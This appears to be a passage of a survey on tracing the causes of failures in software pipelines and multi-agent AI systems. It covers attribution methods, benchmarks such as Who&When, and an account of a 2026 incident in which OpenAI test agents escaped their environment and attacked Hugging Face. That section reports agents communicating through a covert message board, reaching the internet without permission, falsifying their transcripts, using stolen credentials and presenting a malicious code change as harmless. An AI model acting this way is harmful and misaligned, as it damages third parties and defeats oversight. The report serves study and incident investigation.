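| Income and rule, each enough alone | 60 | None | None | 60 corrected |
| Something else | 10 | None | None | None |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

Repairing one component at a time corrects 10 + 20 = 30 of the 90 decisions that the bank could correct. A manager who saw only the single repairs might conclude that neither was worth the money.

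Shapley values divide the 90 between the two components by averaging what each repair adds in either order:

- The estimator adds 10 if the bank repairs it first, and 90 − 20 = 70 if it repairs it second. Its share is 0.5 × (10 + 70) = 40.
- The rule adds 20 if the bank repairs it first, and 90 − 10 = 80 if it repairs it second. Its share is 0.5 × (20 + 80) = 50.

In effect, each component gets the decisions that it spoiled alone plus half of the 60 that both spoiled.

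The shares do not predict what a repair will achieve. Repairing the rule alone corrects 20 decisions, although its share is 50. A different bank, with no overlap between the faults, could have the same shares of 40 and 50, but there repairing the estimator alone would correct 40 decisions and repairing the rule alone would correct 50. An engineer choosing a repair therefore needs the results of the reruns. If the first bank can afford only one repair, it should choose the rule, other things being equal. The second repair, if the bank can afford it, will correct far more decisions than the first.

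The shares are an even weaker guide to responsibility, because they depend on how the investigator divides up the system. Suppose the estimator consists of two modules, and the bank must repair both to get correct incomes. If the investigator counts the modules separately, each gets half of the 10 income-only decisions and a third of the 60 shared ones, which makes 5 + 20 = 25. Together the modules get 50, and the rule's share falls to 20 + 20 = 40. The estimator's share is now larger than the rule's, although the failure is the same, so a company that owned the rule would have a reason to ask for the modules to be counted separately.

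Shapley values also don't account for what people knew or had promised. A data company that warned the bank about its low figures would get the same share as one that hid them.

The number of combinations to estimate also limits the method. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) notes that this number grows exponentially with the number of components. Twenty components have more than a million combinations.

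### BugDoc: searching through the settings

Repair by hand works only if people can see what is wrong with a component's output. *BugDoc*, by Lourenço, Freire and colleagues, instead searches through a pipeline's settings, including which version of each program and data file a run uses. One of its motivating cases, which is real but disguised, resembles the nurse's case. A company's sales forecasts fell sharply because an outside data provider had switched from monthly to weekly figures.

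The simplest of BugDoc's algorithms, Shortcut, starts with a failed run and a successful run that differ in every setting. It then goes through the settings one by one:

1. Copy the successful run's value into the failed run, and rerun.
2. If the run still fails, keep the new value, because the old one was not needed for the failure.
3. If the run now succeeds, put the old value back.

The suspected cause is whichever settings from the failed run remain at the end. With ten settings of two values each, this takes ten reruns, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

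BugDoc defines a root cause as a combination of settings with which every run fails. Lourenço and colleagues warn that this is not a counterfactual cause, because removing it may expose another cause. For example, if Shortcut first swaps in the repaired estimator for one of the 60 applicants whom both faults affected, the refusal remains, so it keeps that change. It then swaps in the repaired rule, the refusal disappears, and it returns the rule as the cause. If it makes the swaps in the opposite order, it returns the estimator. Each answer fits BugDoc's definition, but repairing only the returned component would leave the applicant without a loan. A second algorithm, which builds decision trees, can find several alternative causes, but in the worst case the number of reruns it needs grows exponentially with the number of settings.

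On three real systems, the causes that BugDoc found predicted whether new runs would fail with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 28% to 95% for two earlier methods. One of these tests used 600 runs of 20 minutes each, or 200 hours of computing. At a large software company, BugDoc traced failures on seven days over three months to faulty data files and changed scripts. One script change had replaced two product ratings, good and bad, with four, but a later check still counted only the original two. The search was fairly easy because only four of the pipeline's dozens of settings ever changed.

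The company had to set up a separate copy of the pipeline, keep every version of its data and programs, and write an automatic test for success. BugDoc is limited to values from past runs. It also assumes that the same settings always give the same result, so it offers no guarantee for an intermittent fault like Anthropic's compiler bug.

### Attribution on a causal graph

When nobody can rerun a system, an investigator can try to rerun a statistical model of it. Researchers at Amazon developed two methods that do this with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from each quantity to those it directly affects.

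Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, compare two periods. A simple graph for the bank runs from income to estimated risk to decision, which lets the investigator split the data into three factors:

P(income, risk, decision) = P(income) × P(risk given income) × P(decision given risk)

Each factor describes one mechanism, such as how the risk model turns income into risk. If refusals rose between February and March, the method estimates all three factors for both months. It then swaps March's factors into February's in every order and computes each factor's share of the rise as a Shapley value, much as Leest and colleagues propose for their system maps. A share can be negative if the change in that mechanism partly offset the others. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same idea to a fall in a model's accuracy.

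A second method explains a single extreme event. *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a shop's website that responds very slowly to one customer. The website relies on shipping and buying services and a database, all of which were slow. The method learns from ordinary requests how each service's delay depends on the services it uses. For the slow request, it calculates how much of each service's delay this dependence doesn't explain. It then replaces the unexplained parts with ordinary values and measures how much less likely such a long wait becomes. In this invented case, the method assigns 58% of the blame to the website's own software and 40% to the database. Shipping and buying get 1% each because they were slow mainly because of the database.

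Evidence that such answers are correct comes mostly from simulations. The 2021 method came close to the true shares in simulated data when its statistical model was of the right type, and was less accurate with a more flexible model. On 1994 US census data, it attributed the income gap between men and women almost entirely to differences in occupation among people with the same education, but the graph had only three quantities and there was no known answer to compare the result with. *The PetShop Dataset* (Hardt, Orchard and colleagues, 2023) provides known answers for software systems, with data from a test application that had 68 deliberately introduced faults.

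The 2021 method depends on having the correct graph. With five components, there are about a million (2²⁰) ways to draw the arrows. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom were among the method's inventors, found in simulations that it failed when an arrow was wrong or missing. Even with the correct graph, 30 observations were too few for a reliable answer, so a month of daily figures would not be enough.

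They also used data from two real vendors to compare the method with a simpler one that divides revenue into its arithmetic parts. For the first vendor, the contributions assigned to page views and conversion rate (the share of visitors who buy) were swapped between the two methods. For the second, only the simpler method ranked conversion rate as the second-largest cause. It was not possible to determine from the real data which method was right.

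Zhou and colleagues also object to Shapley values, which average over every order in which the factors could change. If a change in price affects sales, that average includes a case that never happened, in which customers have their new buying habits but the price is still the old one. The alternative Zhou and colleagues propose follows the order of the arrows. It is used for more than 130 business measures and took 1.6 seconds in one analysis, but users must still make sure the arrows they add are correct.

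*Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) notes that the method for single events also assumes the fault does not lie in the connections between components, where many failures between companies begin. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, add that the method relies on statistical models in the extreme range, where the models had the least data to learn from.

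Both methods also require a graph without loops, so they could not represent the feedback between firms in the flash crash. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that allows loops and does not need the graph in advance. But it assumes that relationships are linear and the disturbance is strong, and it produces a shortlist of possible root causes instead of a single answer.

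### SETA: disturbing the input

*SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) alters the input instead of the components. The method runs a system on an ordinary image and on the same image with added fog, snow or noise, then compares what each component does. The tester writes rules about what should stay the same, so nobody needs to know the correct output. For example, an object detector should not find new objects in the foggy version, and the objects it still finds should keep their labels and positions. A run counts as a system failure if any component breaks a rule, and each component's score depends on how often it breaks its own rules in those failed runs.

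Chowdhury and D'Souza tested this on a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles, in which a detector finds objects and passes some of them to five specialised classifiers. The detector had the highest score for all ten kinds of disturbance they list. Three of the classifiers scored zero because they never ran, so their scores don't show that they were reliable.

The published scores also don't fit the paper's formula, by which the components' shares should add up to 1 for each disturbance. They add up to about 0.10 for one kind of noise and 1.05 for brightness. The scores may still rank the components correctly, but readers can't treat them as shares of blame.

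In a check on three image classifiers, SETA estimated each one's accuracy to within two percentage points. It picked the wrong one as the least accurate, although the bottom two were nearly equal. The classifiers ran in parallel, so the check provides little evidence about errors that pass from one component to the next.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores measure correlation, not cause. If fog makes the detector draw a box in the wrong place, a classifier may give a different label only because it received a different part of the image. The method also depends on handwritten rules and exact reruns. More seriously, it tests only consistency, so a detector that misses the same signal in clear weather and in fog passes every check.

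### The nurse's refusal again

The nurse's case, with its switch to after-tax income, shows how much each method asks of an investigator:

| Method | What the bank would need | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair by hand | Her before-tax income, from a payslip | The refusal disappears when someone corrects the figure |
| BugDoc | The data company's old software, still able to run | The new version of the estimator is the cause |
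| Causal graph, two periods | Many applications from before and after the switch | Recorded incomes fell, for reasons unknown |
| Causal graph, one event | A model of ordinary applications | Nothing, because €2,500 is an ordinary income |
| SETA | Rules for each component | Probably nothing, because after-tax figures are consistent with each other |

The test that takes the least work is the best one here, but only because somebody already suspects the income figure and has the right value. To go further, the bank needs either the data company's software or a map that includes the data company. With such a map, the bank could check whether the same bank transactions now led to a lower income figure. That would show whether the estimator had changed or the bank's applicants had.

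Rerunning is even harder when the components are AI agents built on language models, because an agent may take different steps when given the same task again.

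## Who&amp;When: finding the agent and step behind a failure

When a team of AI agents fails, an investigator often has only the transcript of a single run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could read such a transcript and name the agent and step responsible. They built a test collection called Who&When, which most later studies of the problem also use.

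Who&When contains 184 transcripts of failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm designed 126 of these systems, each for a different question, and their runs last at most ten steps. Engineers designed the other system, Magentic-One, by hand. Its orchestrator directs agents with special skills, such as browsing the web or reading files. Its 58 runs last 5 to 130 steps. The questions come from public benchmarks and resemble ordinary research tasks, such as finding the gyms within five miles of a museum in West Virginia.

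### Decisive errors

Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake at step t is decisive if:

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0

In the counterfactual test, the steps before t stay the same and the later ones are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one gets the label.

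The definition therefore has the same trouble when either of two faults is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the invented bank hands the nurse's application to three agents. At step 3, the income agent enters her after-tax pay. At step 6, the records agent attaches a stranger's debt to her file, and at step 9 the decision agent refuses her. Correcting only one of these errors wouldn't get her the loan, so a strict test finds no decisive error. If adjusting the later steps includes removing the stranger's debt, step 3 becomes decisive, and the label lists only the income agent as responsible.

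Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the transcripts, or 27 minutes per transcript. They sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and the three settled these by discussion. The labelling procedure did not include rerunning systems with the suspect step corrected, so a label is the experts' agreed judgement of what would have happened. A method that scored 100% would only have matched that judgement.

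### Three ways to ask a model

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model as the judge. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the transcript contains the mistake, then keeps halving that part until one step remains.

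With GPT-4o as the judge, the average results were as follows:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. A judge that sees the whole run can compare the agents but has difficulty finding one step in a long text. A judge that reads step by step may stop at a harmless slip before it reaches the serious mistake. Even the best score for steps is less than three percentage points above chance, and on the longest runs all three methods scored close to zero.

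The methods were more useful for finding patterns. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of the decisive error. A team could use that result to decide which agent to improve, even though the individual diagnoses are often wrong. An approximate answer may also save time. The all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled error in 43% of the Magentic-One runs.

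### Graphs, simulated corrections and reruns

A transcript is a list, but the steps in it depend on each other in more complicated ways. Step 16 may rely on something from step 4 and on nothing in between. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a method called CHIEF that uses a model to reconstruct these connections:

1. Divide the run into subtasks, and record what each agent saw, thought, did and got back.
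2. Draw arrows between the subtasks, agents and steps that depend on each other.
3. Describe what a good result for each subtask would have looked like.
4. Work backwards from the end to find the subtasks, then the agents, then the steps that fell short.
5. Clear any step that only passed on an earlier mistake, or whose mistake a later step repaired.

CHIEF also has a rule for agents that get stuck in a loop. If the orchestrator keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors, CHIEF attributes the failure to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator tries sensible new plans and another agent keeps failing, CHIEF attributes the failure to that agent.

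The graph alone did not help much. On the Magentic-One runs, giving the judge only the graph lowered its accuracy in naming the agent from 50% to 38%. The full procedure raised it to 78%.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws an arrow from one individual step to a later one only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After choosing a suspect step, it simulates corrections to the neighbouring steps. A model writes a corrected version of the run. DCFA then combines the corrected steps up to a given point with the original steps after it, and a model predicts the final answer. A step's score is how much closer the predicted answer gets to the right one when that step is corrected too, with all the steps before it already corrected.

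In the nurse's case, the system still refuses the loan if the run is corrected up to step 3, but approves it if the run is corrected up to step 6. DCFA's score would therefore point to the records agent as the cause, while the earliest-error rule can point to the income agent.

The DCFA paper also departs from the original definition by counting the error whose correction helps most as decisive when no single correction is enough. In one Magentic-One run, the agents had to find the character missing from a piece of code. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at step 9, and an assistant invented a solution from them at step 12. DCFA chose step 12 because correcting it helped more than correcting either earlier step.

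Neither CHIEF nor DCFA reruns the agents, so their counterfactual tests are a model's predictions. FAMAS, a 2025 method that Wang, Wu and colleagues include in their comparison, runs the failed task again many times and looks for statistical differences between the runs. Another, AgenTracer, trains a small model on counterfactual replays, in which a run continues from an altered step. With the right answer to the question available, the scores on Who&When were:

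| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| AgenTracer | 69.6% | 42.9% | 69.1% | 20.7% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% | 23.8% | 62.1% | 41.4% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| DCFA, best of six models | Not reported | 53.2% | Not reported | 24.1% |

FAMAS, which uses reruns, was the best at identifying the step behind a failure in the long Magentic-One runs, but it used nearly eight times as many tokens on them as CHIEF. Small differences mean little because there are only 58 of these runs, and the gap between CHIEF and DCFA is equivalent to three of them.

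CHIEF's scores, averaged in the same way as the 2025 results, are 73.9% for the agent and 39.1% for the step, up from 53.5% and 14.2%. Newer models may explain part of the improvement, but the methods matter too. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran step-by-step judging and DCFA on the same six models, DCFA had a higher average step score on both the short runs (44.8% against 27.7%) and the Magentic-One runs (20.7% against 13.5%).

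Developers testing a system often know the right answer, but an investigator of a live failure may not. Without the right answer, CHIEF's accuracy in naming the agent fell to 68.8% on the short runs and 72.4% on Magentic-One.

### Where tracing backwards goes wrong

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a simpler graph method on one organisation's workflows for customer service, data analysis and document processing. A model scores every step from 1 to 5, and a step fails if it scores below a threshold. If any of the earlier steps it relies on also failed, AgentEval treats the error as inherited from the lowest-scoring one. Otherwise, it labels the failed step a root cause.

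By this count, 63% of failing steps had inherited their errors. AgentEval chose the same root cause as the experts 72% of the time, compared with 38% for the same judge without the graph. The experts agreed with one another on 81% of cases. These figures can't be compared with the Who&When scores because the runs and labels are different.

Guo and colleagues found three patterns in AgentEval's wrong answers:

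- **Converging branches (41%).** Independent errors met at one step, and AgentEval followed only the worst.
- **Long chains (33%).** The true cause was at least three steps back.
- **Borderline scores (26%).** The true cause scored just above the threshold, so AgentEval treated it as sound.

Long chains are difficult because the judge has to recognise every bad step. If it recognises each one 90% of the time, it will follow a chain of four bad steps only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. An alternative version searched all earlier steps for the lowest score. It was right 75% of the time, but it raised the rate of false attributions from 6% to 14%. Guo and colleagues kept the simpler version because engineers lost more time to distant false leads than they gained from the extra accuracy. Of the simpler version's wrong answers, 72% were only one step away from the true cause.

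They also replaced the suspected root cause with a reference answer in 30 failed runs, and the scores of later steps improved in 26. This is better evidence than a plausible explanation, but the same kind of judge scored the improvement, and a higher score does not guarantee that the task would have succeeded.

During a four-month trial, the median time to find a root cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. The first figure comes from engineers' recollections in a survey and the second from system logs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the same trial, AgentEval traced 23% of the customer service agent's failures to a bug that cut off the company policies the agent retrieved. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by eight percentage points.

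### More than one culprit

Converging branches are a problem for Who&When's labels as well as for the methods, because the labels allow only one culprit per transcript. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested the assumption of a single culprit on a system they could rerun, in which a planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on school maths problems. They added faults, ran three sets of 480 problems, and confirmed the causes of each failure by replay.

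They report that a solver and the aggregator were both at fault in 95% to 98% of the failures. But their counts are 56 of 57 (98%), 43 of 47 (91%) and 39 of 41 (95%), so the range should be 91% to 98%. The total is 138 of 145, or 95%. Labeling only the solver would leave out a cause in almost every case.

However, the design of the pipeline made this result likely. The aggregator had to combine the solvers' answers by a declared rule. Suppose the rule was to report the majority answer, and the solvers gave 12, 12 and 15 when the right answer was 12. The solver's mistake would cause a failure only if the aggregator also broke its rule and reported 15. Correcting either the solver or the aggregator would prevent the failure, so both are causes. In a system with one solver and no duty to check its answer, far fewer failures might be joint.

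Du and Chen also examined Who&When. In 58.7% of its transcripts, an agent such as a verifier or orchestrator stayed silent through the decisive error and wasn't labelled as responsible for the failure. This supports the objection but is weaker evidence than the maths experiment, because Du and Chen inferred these agents' duties from their role names and couldn't replay the transcripts to see whether speaking up would have helped.

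The alternative, Audita, starts with better records. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on, and the record is sealed so that later changes can be detected. After a failure, Audita rules out any message whose effects never reached the outcome. It then reruns the system with the remaining messages changed, and separately checks whether each agent broke a duty declared in advance.

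It gives each cause a degree of responsibility. In simple cases this is 1 / (k + 1), where k is the number of other things that must change before correcting this cause makes a difference:

| Failure | k for each cause | Degree for each cause |
|---|---|---|
| A solver errs and the aggregator lets the error through | 0 | 1 |
| The income agent and the records agent each make an error sufficient for refusal | 1 | 1/2 |

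Unlike Shapley shares, these degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. An agent can be a cause without breaking a duty, or break a duty without affecting the outcome.

On the maths failures, Audita's average error in assigning responsibility was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a model judging the whole transcript. The comparison favours Audita because Du and Chen calculated the correct answers using the same theory of responsibility and duties that Audita uses. When they changed only the declared duties, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

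Another of their tests shows a more general weakness in model judges. They simulated 300 robot accidents that were nobody's fault and gave the judges the option to answer "NONE", but the judges assigned blame every time. Every failed run in Who&When has a labelled culprit, so a judge's score there would not reveal this weakness.

Exact replay in Audita requires fixed models and software that produce identical results, and the agents must communicate only through the recorded channel. The evidence for Audita comes from maths problems and simulated robots. On the Who&When transcripts, which can't be replayed, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, while the ordinary judging methods did so between 41.3% and 51.1% of the time with the same model.

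The cause of a failure may also lie outside the agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviews research and engineers' reports and concludes that many apparent model failures begin elsewhere in the system. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a food delivery company diagnoses failures in its customer service. After confirming a failure, the company's system looks for the cause in the model, the written policy or prompt, a tool, the judge that flagged the conversation, or the infrastructure. Where feasible, it reruns the conversation, changing one of these at a time.

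The company uses the model's mistakes to train the next version. If it trained the model on failures caused by a broken tool, the model might learn to work around the tool, and the tool would stay broken. CARE therefore has a "multi-cause or unknown" label for failures whose cause it can't isolate, but Who&When has no such label.

### AI models as investigators

Companies also use AI models to investigate ordinary software failures, where the cause may be a server, database or network. *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 335 failures in three companies' systems. Each case included half an hour of measurements and asked when the fault began, which component failed, why it failed, or some combination.

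In EviRCA, ordinary code first searches the measurements for anything unusual, and the model receives only short summaries of the findings. With the two models, EviRCA answered 43.9% and 40.6% of the cases completely correctly, compared with 15.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison.

When a case with a single fault went wrong, the most common error was to blame a component further downstream that had a stronger anomaly:

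| What went wrong | Share of failed single-fault cases |
|---|---|
| The model chose a downstream component with a stronger anomaly | 35% |
| The faulty component was missing from the summaries | 22.5% |
| The model chose the wrong reason | 21% |
| The model misread how the fault spread | 14% |

A symptom can be larger than its cause. If a fault slows each database query by 20 milliseconds, a web page that makes 50 queries one after another becomes a second slower. An investigator who ranks components by how much they have slowed down will suspect the page before the database.

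In one case that EviRCA solved, a telecom system slowed down at 4:19 a.m. The summaries listed six possible causes. Two databases had brief spikes, but these came more than 15 minutes too early. One program was slow, and the machine it ran on was unusually busy. The model identified the program as the cause because another program on the same machine was healthy, and a fault in the machine should have affected both. This comparison let the model check whether the machine was at fault without rerunning anything.

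Changing the model made little difference. Depending on the system, both models failed on 81% to 87% of the cases that at least one of them got wrong. Wang, Qin and colleagues attribute this overlap to ambiguous evidence. But they tested only two models, which were similar in ability, so a much stronger model might do better.

Engineers at Anthropic had a similar problem when they used Claude to investigate its own outages. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), reliability engineer Alex Palcuie describes the model as superhuman at reading logs but prone to mistaking correlation for causation. According to daily.dev's summary of the talk, Claude misdiagnosed a broken cache (a store of earlier computations) as a capacity shortage.

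The mistake is understandable, because servers that lose their cache repeat work and become busier. Adding servers might have relieved the symptoms, which would have seemed to confirm the wrong diagnosis. Comparing the work done per request with an earlier day would have been a better test, because a broken cache increases that figure, while extra demand increases the number of requests.

Claude was useful in other investigations. daily.dev reports that it caught a fraud case that staff would have missed. It also reports that Claude's post-mortems were readable but shallow. *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response* describes an outage on New Year's Eve in which Claude Opus 4.5 traced server errors to an unhandled exception. The talk took place in March 2026, so these examples are poor evidence about later models. According to Briefly, Palcuie said that Claude could not yet replace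 the team, but that many team members "would not be surprised" if it eventually could.

### When every agent could have checked

Some failures happen because no agent acted. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same models on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams could act less safely. One reason appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Agents in teams checked less often and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on.

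A rough calculation shows how a larger team can be less careful. Suppose that an agent working alone checks for a certain danger 80% of the time. If four agents each checked that often, independently of one another, at least one would check 99.8% of the time. But if each agent in the team checks only 20% of the time, the chance that anyone does is:

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%

When none of the four agents checks, they all pass the counterfactual test, since a check by any of them would have prevented the failure. The earliest-error rule would assign the failure to whichever agent had the first chance to check, but retraining that agent would do little about the other three.

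Srinivasan and colleagues had more success when they changed how the team was organised. Naming one agent as safety lead or giving the team a shared safety specification helped restore the safer behaviour of a single agent. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. The models were the same with and without a safety lead, so the improvement is evidence that the division of responsibility contributed to the failures, whatever each agent's motives were. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

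A safety lead would also make later investigations easier. If the lead was explicitly assigned to check for a danger and the transcript contains no check, an investigator can identify the omission without deciding which of four silent agents should have spoken.

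## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: investigating a failure of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the attack. Some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so investigators, unlike the judges in the Who&When studies, could not treat the transcripts as accurate records of what the agents did. The two companies at first investigated separately because neither knew that they were looking at the same incident.

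The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

### Signs from May to July

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to a training run in May, in which agents installed software through a shared internal service. On 8 May, OpenAI accidentally gave one agent an impossible task that required files from the internet, which the agent could not reach. The agent tried and failed to get online through the shared service, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anyone had a file missing from its task. More agents found such notes and added their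 own, and the service became an improvised message board.

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this several times:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | No action reported |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run and the message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
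| 5 July | An outage of the shared service, and signs that agents had gained administrator access | Rebuilt the service and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the service | Stopped the ExploitGym runs |

The responders therefore knew about the message board by 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the board or its importance when they dealt with the outage a week later. The information seems to have been lost between groups inside the company.

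The repair on 5 and 6 July was too narrow. OpenAI withdrew the login that all the agents had shared and closed the flaws it had found, but agents still shared the service, and the tests still included tasks that no model had ever solved. By 8 July, agents had found a new way to leave notes and a new way to reach the internet.

OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. It does not say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders cannot judge how alarming the 27 June alert should have looked at the time.

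### Two companies, one break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had shut the agents out by 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model. It wrongly suggested that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Hugging Face had noticed that the attacker's software resembled a security research tool, but it did not mention the possibility that an AI company had lost control of its own test.

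OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. When they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, it replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

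The matching credentials worked like the shared reference numbers that Apple and Goldman Sachs needed for disputes. They were not conclusive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. The case became much stronger when Hugging Face reported that its own records contained both the network address of OpenAI's shared service and the same outside account.

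The discovery also involved some luck. The alarm on 19 July came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to start investigating.

Each company had evidence that the other lacked:

| Holder | Main evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 17,600 recovered actions by the attacker, and a list of stolen credentials | Whose model it was, and the agents' reasoning |
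| OpenAI | Transcripts with written reasoning, the message board, alerts and training records | A full view of the damage at Hugging Face |
| Outside services the agents used | Files and logs in customers' accounts | The purpose of the activity |

The figure of 17,600 comes from Hugging Face's later technical timeline, quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reconstructed the actions from logs that the agents had left in an outside code sandbox. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira concluded from the actions alone that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring fairly cautiously. OpenAI's transcripts show, as the actions could not, that many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

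Early findings of "no evidence" also depended on which records a company had checked. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out that a company may have shipped no unauthorised software even if someone had the access to change it. Hugging Face reported on 16 July that its published software was clean. That is consistent with OpenAI's later report that agents had modified a private code repository at Hugging Face, because the change never reached a release.

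### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then let outsiders examine some of its evidence. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just called for independent inquiries into incidents like this. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

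The investigators worked with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, but OpenAI had cut off access to it, so the investigators could not rerun those agents to test counterfactuals.

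OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The agreement listed seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what they did, and whether they concealed it. These topics were excluded:

- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
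- the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July

The only question directly about causes was whether the benchmark had contributed, and OpenAI had requested that question. The outsiders could therefore fault a test that other people had written but not the way OpenAI had trained its model. OpenAI did publish unflattering findings about the training in its own report, but nobody outside the company checked them.

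The extra visits improved the investigation. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the researchers noted gaps, OpenAI supplied almost every transcript from agents that had used the main message board. The researchers then discovered that a word they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

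To check that the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of this size can support that conclusion. If every message had a match, the true share is very probably at least 97%, because with a share of 97% the chance of all 100 messages matching is only 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

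The set has no comparison group, though. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the board, which would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents. The transcripts of agents that never found the board, or found it and ignored it, might have helped explain how the others differed.

### Using the suspect's model to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, the whole set would contain about two billion words. Three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need roughly 15 years to read them all.

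Wijk and colleagues therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, though they describe the agents as often unreliable. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers caught these errors only after some time and expect that others remain.

The agents doing the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described the change as harmless. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because the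 other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. It would have been useful to have a different company's model check a sample of the same transcripts, because two unrelated models are less likely to make the same excuses. Hugging Face used an unrelated model, GLM-5.2, for its own analysis, but only because the commercial models it tried first refused to process real attack commands.

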